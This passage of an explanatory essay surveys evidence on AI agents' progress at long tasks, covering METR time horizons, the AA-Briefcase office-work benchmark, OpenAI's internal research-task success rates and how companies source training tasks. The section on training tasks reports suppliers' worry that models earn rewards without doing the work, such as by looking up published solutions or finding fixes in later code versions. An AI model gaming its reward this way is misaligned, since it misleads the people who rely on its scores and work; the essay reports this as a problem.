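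METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that don't work. The best agents got more improvement for the money than people did only on budgets of up to about $3,300. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas to be usable in principle, but many weren't very original. A precise measure of success was therefore not enough to make the agents productive researchers.

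Office work is harder to score, and scores depend heavily on whether partial credit counts. In the AA-Briefcase benchmark, agents carry out projects that would take people several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, but some model met at least half the criteria on 60 of the 91 tasks.

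Those results are compatible. An agent with an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. An agent trained on such tasks would therefore depend on partial credit, as the model did on the Manufactoria puzzles. The stronger models mostly missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources, and a scoring program can easily miss such errors too.

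### OpenAI's own research tasks

The most direct evidence about open-ended work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in at least once.

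In November, OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for tasks that agents completed by themselves:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved.

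The figures are also evidence against a constant failure rate, this time on real work. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and the October success rate would have dropped from 46% to 21%. It dropped only to 35%. The March rate would have dropped from 23% to 5%, but OpenAI measured 13%.

Success depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, and that work that seemed complete could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

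Researchers still supplied most of the main ideas behind two recent OpenAI models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, says OpenAI asked its staff where those ideas came from. Those who worked on the later stages of training and on safety credited people with all of them. Some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas together with the agent, and one said that it had suggested important ones. One researcher was confident of having better judgment than the agents for now, but not of keeping that advantage for long.

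Naam compares these internal figures with the benchmarks. By Naam's calculation, the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolated METR horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

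The comparison is useful, but the size of the gap is uncertain because Naam estimates the benchmark horizons from a general capability index and adjusts OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible requests. The two measures also use different human completion times, because METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert can be up to ten times faster. That difference can explain at most a factor of ten in the 33-fold gap. Messier work is a likely cause of the remaining factor of at least three.

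METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

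### How companies obtain training tasks

To train agents on open-ended work, companies need suitable tasks and reliable ways to score them. Barber and Denain collected views from 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell them training environments, and published the results with Epoch AI in early 2026.

Respondents largely agreed that training needs some early successes. Several wanted the model to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of containing at least one success. A task the model never solves might be impossible, so some suppliers check that a second person can solve it without seeing the answer.

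However, one person recommended including some tasks that the model never solves, alongside others that it solves 5% or 30% of the time. The unsolved tasks become learnable after some training, and trainers can discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Another person stressed that tasks should share skills. This advice describes the curriculum used in the controlled experiments, and it suggests that people who train large models also see them start to solve tasks they had never solved before. But this is only testimony, and neither person gave success rates from actual training runs.

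They worried most that models would earn rewards without doing the task. An agent might look up a published solution, or find the fix in a later version of the code. One founder said that making a scorer robust takes many rounds of revision. Many environments are copies of real websites, and a researcher complained that most of these copies are buggy and useless. A model trained on them may learn to cope with faults that the real site doesn't have.

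A task usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and sometimes $20,000 for complex software work. One company estimated that training on a task used about $2,400 of computing, so a cheap but faulty task could waste more money than it saved. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and buyers worried that contractors were using language models to write the tasks. Agents can't yet do this work reliably. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they succeeded at only 29% of OpenAI's tasks that involved building environments for training and testing.

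### The 2025 prediction after twenty months

Kokotajlo proposed doubling the length of training tasks every six months, and Ruthenis expected this to fail somehow. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the schedule would have reached eight hours by September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and its reported horizon of a working week is about five times as long.

Agents have not failed as expected on long software tasks with a clear test of success. METR's central estimate of the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes people, rose from about three hours with GPT-5 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 half a year later. The intervals are wide, but even the low end for Opus 4.6 is five hours. Agents have also solved open mathematical problems, which is further evidence against an early limit on task length.

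But a longer time horizon doesn't show that companies followed Kokotajlo's plan. They don't publish the length of their training tasks, and a founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed still described long tasks as "the future direction". Agents may have improved at long tasks mainly through training on shorter ones, as Lambert inferred for Deep Research. If so, the prediction was too pessimistic about what agents could do, and its claim about training on very long attempts remains largely untested.

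Ruthenis's narrower claim, that progress would stay concentrated where results are easy to verify, has held up better. The failures on METR's judgment tasks and the uneven record at OpenAI both fit it. But OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks roughly doubled in seven months, so progress isn't confined to benchmarks. It is still unclear whether progress will extend to choosing research questions, because researchers delegate that least.

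### Why the source of the gains is unclear

Rising time horizons are good evidence against the claim that success must collapse as tasks get longer, but weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning in particular. METR tests a finished model together with a program that gives it tools and manages its work, and METR chooses and adjusts that program for each model. A longer time horizon could therefore come from a better base model, more reinforcement learning, better tools or a larger token budget.

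Marcus objects to the Mythos result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He thinks much of the recent gain came from conventional software around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that check its output. EdgeBench gives one small measure of such effects. Giving Opus 4.8 a context window of a million tokens instead of 200,000 raised its average score by 4 to 6 points, with no change to its training.

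*METR Time Horizons* credits reinforcement learning with more of the recent growth. It put the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of all computing. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Faisal gives for November 2026, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or other improvements may have taken over.

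METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research but called this figure very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. AI assistance could also have improved the base models, the reinforcement learning and the tools at once, so even with access to internal data, METR's findings don't establish how much reinforcement learning contributed.

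A proper test would run the same long tasks on one model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and budget, and then repeat the comparison with a stronger base model. Only the companies have the models needed to do this.
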